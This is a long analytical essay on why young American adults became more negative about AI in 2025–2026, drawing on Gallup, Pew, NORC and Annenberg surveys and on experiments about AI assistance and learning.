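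The 2025 study covered 3,465 people aged 13 to 28, according to Axios' *Gen Z is still anxiously using AI* (2025). Both age limits rose by a year between the two studies, so they cover the same generation, and younger people entering the sample can't explain the changes in results.

| Gen Z's answers | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes me excited | 36% | 22% |
| AI makes me hopeful | 27% | 18% |
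| AI makes me angry | 22% | 31% |
| AI can help me work faster | 66% | 56% |
| AI can help me learn faster | 53% | 46% |
| AI will help me find accurate information | 43% | 37% |
| AI will help me come up with new ideas | 42% | 31% |

If the two studies had similar design effects, the margin of error for these changes is about ±4 points, and all of them are larger than that. Anxiety hardly changed, and curiosity was the most common feeling, at 49%.

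Young people's feelings about AI got worse, but how often they used it did not change significantly. In 2026, 22% used it daily, 29% weekly, 11% monthly and 20% every few months, while 19% never used it.

More respondents expected AI to hurt their creativity (38%) than to help it (31%), and 42% expected it to hurt their critical thinking. The study found no significant change since 2025 in concern about critical thinking, but fewer people expected AI to be useful. That drop could raise the share of Bentley-Gallup respondents who say AI does more harm than good, because people whose fears haven't changed may stop choosing the neutral answer when they expect fewer benefits.

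Eight in ten respondents also said that "AI designed to mainly complete tasks faster" was likely to make learning more difficult in the future, although only 34% said "very likely". The question's wording probably raised these figures, since it suggests a tool for taking shortcuts rather than a tutor.

Among school pupils, 74% thought AI of this kind would make learning harder, compared with 83% of Gen Z adults. The 9-point difference is larger than its margin of error of about ±6 points. If the worry came mainly from daily life in a classroom, pupils would probably be at least as worried as adults. Adults may have a better sense of what they gained from doing the work themselves, or they may be thinking of younger people. Some of the adults are also still in college.

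About half of pupils (52%, up from 47%) said they would need to know how to use AI for further study, and 48% said the same of their future careers. According to Hrynowski, young people aren't using AI more often, but their schools and workplaces are. Some young people may resent having to learn a tool they distrust.

Respondents with jobs were no more enthusiastic. Only 15% said the benefits of AI in the workforce outweighed the risks, down from 20% in 2025. When asked which work they would trust more, 69% chose work done by a person without AI, 28% chose work done by a person with AI's help, and almost nobody chose work done by AI alone. These answers suggest that doubts about the quality of AI's work extend well beyond the classroom.

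### Lazier and less smart

In October 2025, a survey led by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School asked nearly 2,500 US adults aged 18 to 28 more directly about AI's effect on the mind. *Gen Z believes using AI is making their colleagues dumb and lazy* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that 79% believed AI makes people lazier and 62% worried that it makes people less smart. EMARKETER's *Study shows Gen Z relies on AI for work* reports that 65% of respondents also said AI weakens critical thinking.

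These numbers are much higher than the 42% in the Gen Z study who expected AI to hurt their critical thinking. One reason may be that the Wharton-led survey asked about people in general, whereas the Gen Z study asked about respondents' own lives. Benjamin Lira Luttges, who led the research, points to the better-than-average effect, most people's tendency to rate themselves above average. Respondents may think AI makes other people lazy but that they use it well. Young adults who are happy with their own use of AI could then answer "more harm" in the Bentley-Gallup survey because they worry about its effect on other people's minds.

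Worry about laziness doesn't stop people from using AI. *How Gen Z Uses Gen AI* (Lira, Folk and colleagues, 2026) describes a complicated relationship with the technology. According to The Up and Up's *Good luck banning AI*, nearly half of respondents used it for help with writing, and 65% used it instead of Google.

RAND found a similar combination among students. eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises as concerns grow* (2026) reports that the share who used AI for homework rose from 48% to 62% between May and December 2025. The share who said that using AI for schoolwork harms critical thinking rose from 54% in February to 67% in December. CSBA's *Students express mixed feelings on AI use for homework* puts that share at 78% among students who didn't use AI, which implies about 60% among those who did.

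RAND's results and the Gen Z study seem to disagree about whether this worry grew during 2025. This may be partly because RAND surveyed only students. Education Week (2026) reports that concern rose from 48% to 68% among middle school students and from 55% to 65% among high school students. Most of these students are too young for the Bentley-Gallup survey. Among college students, 70% were concerned in December.

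### Whether AI help reduces learning

Experiments give young people some reason to worry, but the results depend heavily on how people use AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. Some participants worked on a set of problems with a sidebar chatbot that already had the solutions, while others worked without one. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone the same three final problems. Participants could skip problems and faced no penalty for wrong answers, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

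| Final problems, without AI | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI help | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

People who had received AI help did worse each time. The first experiment probably overstates the effect because the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems. This removed weak participants from the group without AI but not those who had copied answers from the chatbot. The second experiment tested participants beforehand to avoid this, and the difference in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

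In that second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems. People who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so people who asked for answers may have differed in other ways, although the groups did about equally well on the test beforehand. The experiments took only about 15 minutes, and Liu and colleagues don't know whether the effect lasts or builds up with daily use.

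An experiment with college students found the opposite. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students could use AI in only half of the sessions. Everyone then took a test without AI and returned a week later for another test and essay, also without AI.

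Students without AI got 56% of the questions right on the first test, and those with access scored about 7 points higher. Rule-breaking on the test may account for about a fifth of that gain. A week later the advantage was about 4 points, which could be due to chance. Students with access spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching, and they enjoyed the task more.

Again, the outcome varied with how students used AI. Most of those who used it asked for explanations, and they were still ahead a week later. The 9% who had AI do the work handed in much better first essays but had no advantage on the second. That group was tiny, and its members chose to work that way, so this comparison is only suggestive.

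Liu and colleagues' participants had ready-made answers and no reason to learn, whereas Contractor and Reyes's undergraduates knew that a test was coming and could earn more by doing well. The undergraduates also had a fixed amount of time. In ordinary coursework, students can use AI to finish early and do something else, and Contractor and Reyes caution that their results don't mean AI will raise learning overall. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), an observational study of millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform, supports that caution. It reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on math problems and what they learned from them.

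School pupils may be more at risk than undergraduates. Bastani and colleagues ran a 2025 trial with about 1,000 high school students. Those who practiced math with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better than other students during practice, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave teacher-designed hints reduced the harm. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) points out that this doesn't show the hints improved learning compared with having no AI.

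Contractor and Reyes also combined the results of 14 other experiments and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations on tests taken without AI, enough to move a student from the middle of a class to about the 58th percentile. Many of those experiments used chatbots built or restricted for teaching, so the average may not apply to a student using an ordinary chatbot to meet a deadline.

Young people's fear of thinking less is reasonable if they mean people who copy AI's answers, but the evidence doesn't support a general belief that AI makes its users less intelligent. Students seem to understand the difference. Contractor and Reyes asked students how AI affects learning, and 69% of those who named any effect named both a helpful one and a harmful one.

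### Young adults who have left education

A large share of people aged 18 to 29 finished their education before ChatGPT was released. Those who graduated from college at 22 in the summer of 2022 or earlier were about 26 or older in May 2026, and ages 26 to 29 make up a third of the age range. Those who left education after high school had done so before the release if they were about 22 or older in May 2026, and ages 22 to 29 make up two-thirds of the range.

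The number of young adults with such experience is growing, but too slowly to explain the 20-point rise in the harm share. On the same assumptions, the share of college graduates and students in the age group who had studied while ChatGPT existed rose from about half in May 2024 to about two-thirds in May 2026. Even if this experience made a person 30 points more likely to say that AI does more harm than good, which is a generous assumption, the increase would account for only about 5 of the 20 points.

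The explanation can still work if those who were students became more negative over time, or if worry about learning spread to people who had left education. The high figure for Gen Z adults on future learning suggests it did spread. Young adults have younger siblings and friends at college, and some have children. But if the worry reaches people with no direct experience of AI in the classroom, it could reach people over 30 too, so the explanation needs a reason why it would affect them less.

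The early survey results also fit this explanation poorly. By May 2024, students had had access to ChatGPT for three terms, and cheating had been an obvious concern from the start. Yet the share of young adults who said AI does more harm than good was slightly lower than in 2023. Suspicion and confusion at school didn't turn the age group against AI straight away, although students may have taken longer to notice the effects of relying on it.

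### Accepting help with homework

The Bentley-Gallup survey contains evidence against the classroom explanation. Only 56% of young adults were concerned about AI helping students with homework or studying, compared with 65% to 78% of older age groups (Gallup, 2025). If objections to AI in education had produced the age gap, young adults should have been at least as concerned about this use as older people.

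Gallup found that 29% of U.S. adults in 2026 thought AI was better than people at helping students with homework or studying, up from 26% in 2023. It was the only task on which that share increased. Gallup's article doesn't include the result by age.

The explanation may still hold, because a student can see nothing wrong with asking a chatbot to explain a math problem and still worry about what ten years of doing so will do to a generation. RAND found that most students didn't regard using AI to brainstorm or look up facts as cheating, even though two-thirds thought AI use harmed critical thinking. The word "helping" may also have led respondents to think of acceptable uses. Parents and grandparents, who don't see how students use AI, may be more likely to imagine it writing the essay.

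The reply explains the homework answers, but it explains the age gap only if young people fear the long-term effect more than older people do. Two polls from 2025 provide some evidence that they do. In Quinnipiac's April poll, Gen Z was the generation most negative about AI in education, by at least 11 points. In a Pew survey that year, 61% of young adults said AI would worsen people's ability to think creatively, roughly 20 points more than among people 65 and over, according to the think tank Brookings. So at about the same time, young adults were relatively relaxed about homework help but more pessimistic than older people about AI's effect on education and thinking.

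This is better evidence than anything in the national job forecasts of 2025, in which young adults were more hopeful than their elders. It suggests that fear of thinking less could have contributed to the age gap that had opened by then. But Pew found an equally large age difference on relationships, where 58% of young adults expected AI to erode people's ability to form meaningful ones. Their pessimism about creative thinking may have been part of a broader unease about what AI does to people.

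The classroom explanation is weaker for the following year. By March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found Millennials and Gen X about as negative as Gen Z about AI in education, because older people had become much more negative while Gen Z had moved only 4 points. Since this worry grew so little among young people and older generations came to share it, it probably explains only a small part of the 2026 rise in the share of young adults who see AI as harmful.

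## Whether using AI makes young people like it less

Young adults are more likely than other age groups to use AI chatbots and, on several measures, have the worst opinion of AI. Many commentators think they dislike AI because they use it more. Abrams (2026), in *The kids are right about AI*, calls the combination "a noteworthy correlation". CleanTechnica's *With Wider Use, The Dangers Of AI Become Apparent To More People* (2026) links use to dislike in its headline, and Fortune wrote in April that young people feel worse about AI the more they engage with it. NextDraft's *Life is an Information Superhighway* quotes Nilay Patel of the technology site The Verge as saying that Gen Z seems to hate AI "more and more as they encounter it".

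In most surveys that compare individuals, people who use AI tend to think better of it than people who don't, and this is true among the young as well. These findings point against the view that young adults are more negative because they use AI more. If that view is right, older people will also come to like AI less as they use it more.

### Who uses AI most

*How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports chatbot use from Pew's February survey. The last row of the table comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center. Heavy users in that row are people who said they had used AI "many times" or "almost every day" in the past month.

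| | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ever use chatbots, 2024 (Pew) | 55% | 41% | 25% | 12% |
| Ever use chatbots, 2026 (Pew) | 66% | 61% | 42% | 23% |
| Use chatbots daily, 2026 (Pew) | 31% | 34% | 19% | 7% |
| Heavy users of AI, summer 2026 (Annenberg) | 37% | 46% | 29% | 21% |

Young adults lead other age groups only in the share who ever use chatbots, and only slightly. People aged 30 to 49 are at least as likely to use AI often, yet they are less negative about its future effects. Pew changed its question slightly between 2024 and 2026, so the growth figures are approximate.

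The *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from NORC, a survey research organization, covers AI in general and so reports more users. In November 2025, 73% of people aged 18 to 29 used it at least occasionally in their personal lives, compared with 65% of those aged 30 to 44, 66% of those aged 45 to 59 and 50% of those 60 and over. At work, the rate was 58% or 59% in each of the three younger groups.

Young adults' lead in AI use was also recent. In NORC's April 2025 survey, 54% of them used AI personally, compared with 61% of people aged 30 to 44. A month later, young adults were the most negative age group in the Bentley-Gallup survey.

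In Singapore, young people seem to view AI negatively without using it heavily. In a survey by the news site AsiaOne, people under 35 used AI least and were more likely to think its impact was negative (*Young adults under 35 report lowest AI adoption*, 2026).

### Age groups and individuals

A pattern between groups need not hold for the people within them. Statisticians call the mistake of assuming that it does the ecological fallacy. The following invented figures show how it could arise here:

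| Age group | Share who use AI | Users who are negative | Non-users who are negative | Whole group negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 80% | 40% | 60% | 44% |
| Middle-aged | 60% | 30% | 50% | 38% |
| Old | 30% | 20% | 40% | 34% |

The last column is an average of the two before it, weighted by the share of users. For the young group, it is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 60, or 44%.

In this example, users in every age group are 20 points less negative than non-users. Young people use AI the most but are still the most negative, because something else makes both users and non-users among them more negative. Their higher use narrows the age difference. If only 30% of them used AI, as in the old group, 54% would be negative.

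Real data could look like this or like the reverse, with users more negative than non-users. Finding out which requires comparing individuals.

### What users think

Gallup's 2026 study of Gen Z shows a strong link between frequent use and positive feelings. The Walton Family Foundation, GSV Ventures and Gallup report these results:

| AI makes me… | Daily users | People who never use AI |
|---|---|---|
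| Curious | 69% | 28% |
| Excited | 44% | 4% |
| Hopeful | 38% | 2% |
| Anxious | 28% | 60% |
| Angry | 18% | 59% |

In the Wharton-led survey of young adults, too, frequent users worried less about AI's effect on intelligence and motivation, Rogelberg reports. NORC found the same pattern among adults of all ages in November 2025, when 31% of daily users expected AI to make society worse over the next 20 years, compared with 47% of weekly users, 63% of occasional users and 65% of people who never used it.

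Annenberg's results are similar, although heavy use doesn't go with a better opinion on every subject:

| Share expecting a negative impact (2026) | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the US overall (June–July) | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| On education (June–July) | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| On government services (February–March) | 40% | 33% | 24% |
| On jobs (June–July) | 58% | 59% | 57% |
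| On privacy (June–July) | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Heavy users may have found AI useful for learning, which would improve their opinion of its effect on education. They learn little from using a chatbot about what will happen to jobs or personal data, so they can enjoy using AI and still think it will harm the country. On jobs and personal data, they are as likely as non-users to expect a negative impact, though less likely to expect a *very* negative one (26% versus 41% on jobs).

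Annenberg doesn't publish results for young users and older users separately, but its tables allow a rough test. Suppose that opinion depended only on how much people use AI, so that 54% of non-users, 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users were negative at every age. The mix of users in each age group would then produce the shares in the first row:

| Negative about AI's impact on the US, summer 2026 | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
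|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from use alone | 38% | 37% | 40% | 42% |
| Actual | 47% | 42% | 40% | 30% |

If views of AI depended only on use, young adults would be about 4 points less negative than the oldest group, but they are 17 points more negative. The test probably understates the link between use and approval, because non-users tend to be older and older people are less negative. Comparing people of the same age would probably show a wider gap between users and non-users.

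Pew's question about creativity does allow a comparison of users by age, and young users are more critical than older ones, as in the invented example. Among chatbot users under 30, about 38% say chatbots help their creativity and 30% say chatbots hurt it, compared with about 48% and 17% of users aged 50 to 64. However, Gottfried and colleagues found little difference by age on other effects, such as productivity.

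The evidence on knowledge of AI, as distinct from use, is more mixed. Gallup reported that in the 2024 Bentley-Gallup survey, people who knew more about AI were generally less concerned about its effects. But among the 9% who called themselves extremely knowledgeable, 31% said AI does more harm than good, the same share as among all adults. The main difference was that more of them said it does more good than harm (22% versus 13%), and fewer seem to have been neutral.

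### Whether users are souring

A better argument for the commentators' view is that people might start out enthusiastic about AI and become disappointed after a year or two. Frequent users could then be more positive than non-users at any given time, even if using AI was making them less enthusiastic.

CleanTechnica quotes John Protzko, a psychologist at Central Connecticut State University, as saying that people tend to find a technology frightening when they don't use it. This fits the anger among non-users. But he thinks regular users are coming to like AI less because they see its shortcomings. He uses it every day and considers it deeply flawed. He also mentions companies that adopt AI in the hope of hiring fewer beginners, which people can object to whether or not they use it.

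Daily AI users in Gen Z became less enthusiastic about it between 2025 and 2026. The share who felt excited about AI fell 18 points, and the share who felt hopeful fell 11. Zach Hrynowski of Gallup told Route Fifty that they had also become angrier, but the published report describes their anger as statistically similar to the year before.

If using AI caused the disappointment, enthusiasm should have fallen more among daily users than among everyone else. Daily users were about 22% of Gen Z in both years, so simple arithmetic gives estimates for the rest:

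| Gen Z excited about AI | 2025 | 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily users | 62% | 44% | −18 |
| Everyone else (estimate) | 29% | 16% | −13 |
| All | 36% | 22% | −14 |

Excitement fell by more points among daily users than among everyone else, but it started higher. Proportionally, it fell by a little under a third among daily users and by nearly half among everyone else. This looks more like the effect of something that reached all young people than of disappointment among the heaviest users.

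Changes in use also fail to match changes in opinion:

- Between 2024 and 2026, chatbot use rose by 20 points among people aged 30 to 49 and by 11 points among young adults. In surveys by the Pew Research Center over roughly the same period, concern about AI rose by only 4 points in the older group and by 16 in the younger.
- Among people aged 50 to 64, use rose 17 points and concern fell 9.
- Gottfried and colleagues report that the share of all adults who had used ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 34% in 2025. Over the same two years, the Bentley-Gallup harm share fell from 40% to 31%.
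- In the year to February 2026, ChatGPT use rose in every age group except young adults, whose harm share then showed the largest rise in May.

Familiarity with AI and negative views of it have both increased in all age groups, as Gallup notes, but this doesn't show that one caused the other. Negative views rose most in the age group whose use grew least, so growing use is a poor explanation for the rise.

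### Whether people use AI because they like it

None of this proves that using AI makes people like it. People who like AI choose to use it and people who dislike it avoid it, which would produce the same difference between users and non-users even if use had no effect on opinion. NORC's conclusion from its figures that trust and use reinforce each other is plausible, but a survey that measures both at the same time can't establish it. Fortune's suggestion that young people's anxiety may fade as they use AI more has the same weakness.

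Young people who don't use AI seem especially likely to have chosen not to. In a survey by the market research company Numerator, 57% of Gen Z non-users said they weren't open to adopting AI, compared with 32% of baby boomer non-users, according to Fortune (2026). A 22-year-old non-user has almost certainly heard of ChatGPT and has friends who use it, whereas a 70-year-old may simply never have tried a chatbot. Choice probably explains some of the anger among young non-users.

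Other people also influence whether someone uses AI. The Gen Z study found that children whose parents often use AI are much more likely to do so themselves. Schools and employers may require it, and the same Fortune article argues that this is one reason for the backlash, since AI came to young people "as an assignment, not an adventure". Teenagers took up video games and smartphones before their parents did, whereas executives and politicians promoted AI to teenagers.

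Required use weakens the link between using AI and approving of it. It can also make users look disillusioned when nobody has changed their mind. Suppose 20 students use AI every day and all of them like it. If a new course makes ten more students use it daily and none of them like it, the share of daily users who like AI falls from 100% to 67%. Something similar may have contributed to the fall in excitement among Gen Z's daily users. But the share of Gen Z using AI daily didn't grow, so reluctant users would have had to replace enthusiasts who started using it less.

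It isn't clear how many young people are required to use AI. Among employed young adults, 41% use chatbots for tasks at work, about the same as workers aged 30 to 49 (43%), but Pew didn't ask whether they had a choice. Only 28% of pupils in the Gen Z study said their school provides AI tools for schoolwork. In Annenberg's surveys, the share of young adults who used AI almost every day fell from 25% in late winter to 14% in summer, when most students have no coursework. This drop suggests that some of their use depends on their studies, but near-daily use also fell by 5 or 6 points in each older group, and the samples are small.

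A good test would follow the same people over time, or randomly give some people access to AI and then ask what they think of it. Contractor and Reyes's experiment with undergraduates came close. Students with access to AI enjoyed their essay task more, but students can enjoy a task more with AI without approving of AI. Annenberg has interviewed 1,241 people twice about their use of AI and their opinions of it, but has not published whether those who began to use AI more became more positive or negative about it.

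### Younger people and earlier technologies

Young people have usually been less wary of new technology than older people. Pew found that 53% of people aged 50 and over said widespread use of driverless cars would be a bad idea for society, compared with 37% of younger adults, as reported in the World Economic Forum's *Older Americans are more concerned than younger adults* (2022).

Psychologists Smiley and Fisher (2022) offer an explanation in *The Golden Age Is Behind Us*. They told people about an unfamiliar technology and varied the date when it had supposedly appeared. People rated it more favorably if they thought it had appeared before they were born. In three further studies of real technologies, a person's age when a technology was invented strongly predicted their attitude to it. People seem to accept technologies that already existed when they were small and to distrust later ones.

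Bloomberg's Walter Frick called young people's pessimism about AI unusual. According to CleanTechnica, he cited a 2023 study which found that older people are more likely to think new technologies are dangerous. The study is almost certainly Protzko's *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* (2023). In that study, 1,500 American adults were given a list of technologies and social changes in December 2019 and marked which they had grown up with and which they thought were corrupting the young. People were less likely to call something corrupting if they had grown up with it.

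The study found only limited support for the idea that young people welcome whatever is new. Age made little difference, adding at most about 4 points over 40 years. Among those who had grown up with social media, 66% still called it corrupting, compared with 74% of everyone. In a 2023 Harris poll covered by Fortune (2023), 58% of Gen Z and Millennials believed that technology drives people apart, compared with 48% of Gen X and 47% of baby boomers.

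The youngest respondents to the Bentley-Gallup survey in May 2026 were about 14 when ChatGPT appeared, so none of them grew up with chatbots from early childhood. Smiley and Fisher's results still suggest that young adults should be the least negative age group, and in 2023 they were. This usual age pattern reversed within two or three years, so an explanation has to account for the reversal rather than for a dislike that was there from the start.

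### Age, period or cohort

How long young adults' views will last depends on whether they come from an age, cohort or period effect. If they come from an age effect, today's young adults will become less negative as they pass 30, and new 18-year-olds will take their place. If they come from a cohort effect, the dividing line will move up with this generation, to about age 35 by 2031. A period effect will last only until events change, and it can be stronger for some ages, as when a weak job market mostly hurts people looking for their first job.

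Neither an age effect nor a cohort effect can explain how quickly young adults' views changed. A fixed age effect would have made them more negative than older adults in 2023 too, but they were less negative that year. A cohort effect changes the age group's views only as people enter and leave the group, which is too slow to account for the 20-point rise since 2024.

The one-year fall in excitement in the Gen Z study, which followed a single generation, supports the same conclusion. Growing a year older can't normally have so large an effect, because then hardly anyone would still be excited about AI by 29. Something in 2025 and 2026 changed young people's minds, and it affected them more than older adults.

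It is much harder to tell whether the change will stay with this generation. Suppose each of the three effects adds a constant amount per year:

harm share = *a* × age + *p* × survey year + *c* × birth year

Birth year is the survey year minus age, so the same equation can be written as:

harm share = (*a* − *c*) × age + (*p* + *c*) × survey year

Surveys can measure the two amounts in brackets but not *a*, *p* and *c* separately. For example, the harm share could be half a point lower for each extra year of age in every survey, and stay the same from one survey to the next at any given age. That could happen because people become half a point less negative with each year of age. It could also happen because each generation is more negative for life than the one before, while events make everybody half a point more positive each year. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, and more waves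 of the survey wouldn't separate them without a further assumption, such as that aging has the same effect in every generation.

Real opinion doesn't change so smoothly, which makes cohort effects easier to identify. If opinion differed sharply between people under and over 30, and the dividing age rose to 31, 32 and 33 over the next three years, a cohort effect would be the natural explanation. But the four Bentley-Gallup waves that asked about AI cover only three years, and young adults weren't clearly more negative than older ones until the last one. Gallup also publishes its results in wide age bands, which would hide a shift of a year or two.

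Gallup could look separately at people aged 30 to 32 in 2026, who were young adults in 2023. If they took part in proportion to their share of the population, the sample would include about 160 of them, and their harm share would have a margin of error of about ±12 points, wider than the 10-point gap between young adults and everyone else. By 2031, about two-fifths of the young adults of 2026 will have turned 30, and comparing them with the new young adults will be more informative.

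## Distrust of business, other objections and general pessimism

Fear for jobs, experiences at school and personal use of AI leave much of the change in young adults' opinion unexplained. Other possible explanations are distrust of the companies behind AI, concern about its effects on the environment and creative work, young people's politics and gender, and a pessimism that extends far beyond AI. Polls could test predictions from each explanation, but the published results test only some of those predictions.

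| Explanation | What it predicts | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust of companies | Young adults' distrust grows when their harm share does | On companies' use of AI, but not on companies in general |
| Environmental objections | People who turn against data centers also turn against AI | Over four months of 2026, for all ages together |
| Objections to AI-made content | Young people dislike it most, and their dislike has grown since 2024 | On the age difference, but not on the growth |
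| Politics and gender | The age gap shrinks when pollsters compare people of the same party and gender | None directly, but rough estimates are possible |
| General pessimism | Young adults' views of business, government and the economy worsened as much as their views of AI | For all adults, but not for young adults |

### Distrust of companies

On this account, young people judge AI by the companies that build and use it. They already had a low opinion of business, and as AI spread through products and workplaces, they came to see it as another way companies gain by harming other people.

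Young adults viewed business less favorably than older adults before the 2026 survey. In 2025, Gallup found that 56% of young adults thought businesses had a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 68% of people over 45. If 400 young adults took part, the margin of error for this 12-point difference is about ±9 points, so the difference is probably real.

But young adults' low opinion of business is older than their turn against AI. The Hill's *Most say businesses impact peoples’ lives positively* reports that in the 2023 Bentley-Gallup survey, adults under 45 were far less likely than others to think large businesses had a positive impact. Yet young adults were less likely than older adults to call AI harmful that year. A low opinion of companies therefore doesn't automatically lead to a low opinion of AI. For it to explain the change, young people would also have had to start thinking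 of AI as something companies do to them, and no poll has tracked whether they did.

The closest measure is trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, which fell among young adults only in 2026. The method used earlier for job forecasts gives a rough estimate of how much this fall could have added to the share of young adults who said "more harm". In 2024, 31% of all adults said "more harm", and 55% of them had no trust at all in businesses' use of AI, so about 17% of adults gave both answers. Since 33% of all adults had no trust at all, about 52% of that group (17 / 33) said "more harm", compared with about 21% of everyone else.

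That is a difference of 31 points. Complete distrust rose 12 points among young adults in 2026. If distrust caused the whole difference, this increase would account for a little under 4 points (0.12 × 31) of the 11-point rise in the harm share, slightly more than job forecasts could explain. The two estimates can't simply be added, because many of the people who distrust companies also expect job losses.

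Distrust explains almost nothing about 2025, when young adults trusted businesses' use of AI about as much as older adults did.

Stewart and Tanner (2026), in *Policy—not PR—will determine Gen Z’s trust in AI*, describe the backlash as the continuation of a decade in which young people lost trust in technology and social media companies. They cite a 2023 analysis by Brookings, where they work, which found that the youngest group had lost confidence in big technology companies faster than any other. That analysis also warned that the public's initial goodwill toward new technologies such as language models would probably fade sooner than in the past.

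The warning deserves some credit because it came before young adults' harm share rose quickly from its 2024 low. But a shorter honeymoon would produce an age gap only if it ended sooner or more abruptly for the young, as their faster loss of confidence in technology companies would suggest.

### Rules or reassurance

Stewart and Tanner think technology executives have noticed the backlash against AI and responded with public relations, for example by talking less about mass layoffs and more about AI helping people work. They argue that this response misreads young people, who know AI well and object to it because they expect it to leave them worse off.

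They think the way to change that expectation is to change who bears the costs. They want governments to set binding rules for AI, as they did to protect workers, intellectual property and the environment when earlier technologies spread. A company's promise to pay for its data centers' electricity is voluntary, so it gives the public little protection.

The best case for the opposite view begins with Axios's point that job losses to AI are much rarer than people think. Axios attributes part of the bad mood to alarming headlines and predictions. Stewart and Tanner themselves write that AI isn't causing mass disruption of the labor market now, and that some companies may be blaming it for layoffs they would have made anyway. If so, executives have helped to frighten young people with inaccurate statements.

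In the 2024 Bentley-Gallup survey, 57% of Americans said that transparency about how businesses use AI would ease their concerns, according to the marketing magazine Merca2.0. Trust in businesses' use of AI rose by 10 points between 2023 and 2025 without any comprehensive federal law on AI, so new rules can't be the only thing that raises it.

This case also has weaknesses. People are not very good at predicting what would reassure them, and a company that young people distrust may alarm them more easily than it calms them. Some favorable messages have clearly failed. Graduates at Middle Tennessee State University, for example, booed a record-label executive who praised AI, and he told them to "deal with it".

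A different problem with the argument for rules is that Americans trust the government even less than they trust business. Bentley University reported that in 2026, 41% of adults trusted businesses to act in society's best interest, while 74% did not trust the federal government to do so. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024, and that about six in ten lacked confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly.

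A lack of regulation doesn't seem to explain why young adults are more negative about AI than older people. In the summer of 2026, 74% of young adults told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 64% to 70% of the older groups. Young adults were only slightly more likely to say this than people over 65, although they are far more negative about AI's effect on the country.

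Whittaker (2026), the chief executive of Just Capital, argues in *Americans worry capitalism won’t work for them in the AI era* that companies can show people through their own conduct that capitalism will still work for them.

Nobody in this debate has strong evidence about what would win young people back. States have passed different laws on AI, so pollsters could check whether young people's trust rises where new protections take effect. Researchers could also randomly assign people to see different messages and measure their opinions a few weeks later. Stewart and Tanner cite neither kind of study, and the 57% figure doesn't provide the same evidence.

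### Energy, water and climate

Besides fears about work, Marco Marabelli of Bentley University pointed to young people's greater concern for the environment.

Polls support him on the age difference. Annenberg asked about several effects of AI that people might associate with data centers, and about building new ones nearby:

| 2026 | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to harm the environment (June–July) | 67% | 53% | 41% | 35% |
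| Expect AI to worsen household utility costs (February–March) | 53% | 43% | 31% | 25% |
| Oppose new data centers in their area (February–March) | 58% | 52% | 45% | 41% |
| Oppose new data centers in their area (June–July) | 70% | 60% | 58% | 57% |

Part of the gap between the youngest and oldest groups on the environment comes from older people who aren't sure. Leaving them out narrows the gap from 32 points to about 25, which is still large.

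Stewart and Tanner report similar results from other surveys. In one, 54% of adults under 30 said data centers have a mostly negative effect on the environment. In another, 49% of Gen Z were extremely or very concerned about that effect, compared with 37% of all adults.

It is less clear that these worries turned young people against AI as a whole. Annenberg's two waves are an unusually good test of this because most respondents took part in both. Among the people interviewed twice, opposition to local data centers rose by about 12 points over those four months, while the share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country fell by about 1 point, a change small enough to be due to chance. Among young adults, too, opposition rose while negative views of AI's impact did not.

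People can evidently turn against data centers without turning against AI. Some may dislike having a large building nearby, or expect it to raise their electricity bills. But four months is a short time, and a person who was already negative about AI could only show a further change on this measure by choosing "very negative" instead of "somewhat negative".

The timing is also a problem for the environmental explanation. In the 2025 Bentley-Gallup survey, 19% of young adults thought businesses were good for the environment, compared with 30% of people 60 and over, and Gallup described young adults as "remaining" the most skeptical. If young people have long worried more about the environment, that worry was present in 2023 and 2024, when they were less negative than older adults about AI. It could explain the change since then only if they learned later how much energy AI uses. That is plausible,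 since disputes over data centers have become much more prominent, but Annenberg's age figures on the subject begin in February 2026, after the age gap had opened.

### Advertising and creative work

In the 2026 Bentley-Gallup survey, Gallup asked for the first time how people feel about businesses using AI to create advertisements. Young adults differed from everyone else more sharply on this question than on the one about harm. Among all adults, 49% had a negative view, 19% had a positive one and 32% were neutral.

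| Negative view of businesses using AI to create ads | Share |
|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 66% |
| Aged 30–44 | 51% |
| Aged 45–59 | 38% |
| Aged 60 and over | 46% |
| Democrats | 59% |
| Independents | 49% |
| Republicans | 36% |

By the usual calculation, about 45% of adults over 30 had a negative view. The age gap is therefore about 21 points, well beyond its margin of error of about ±8 points and twice the gap on the harm question.

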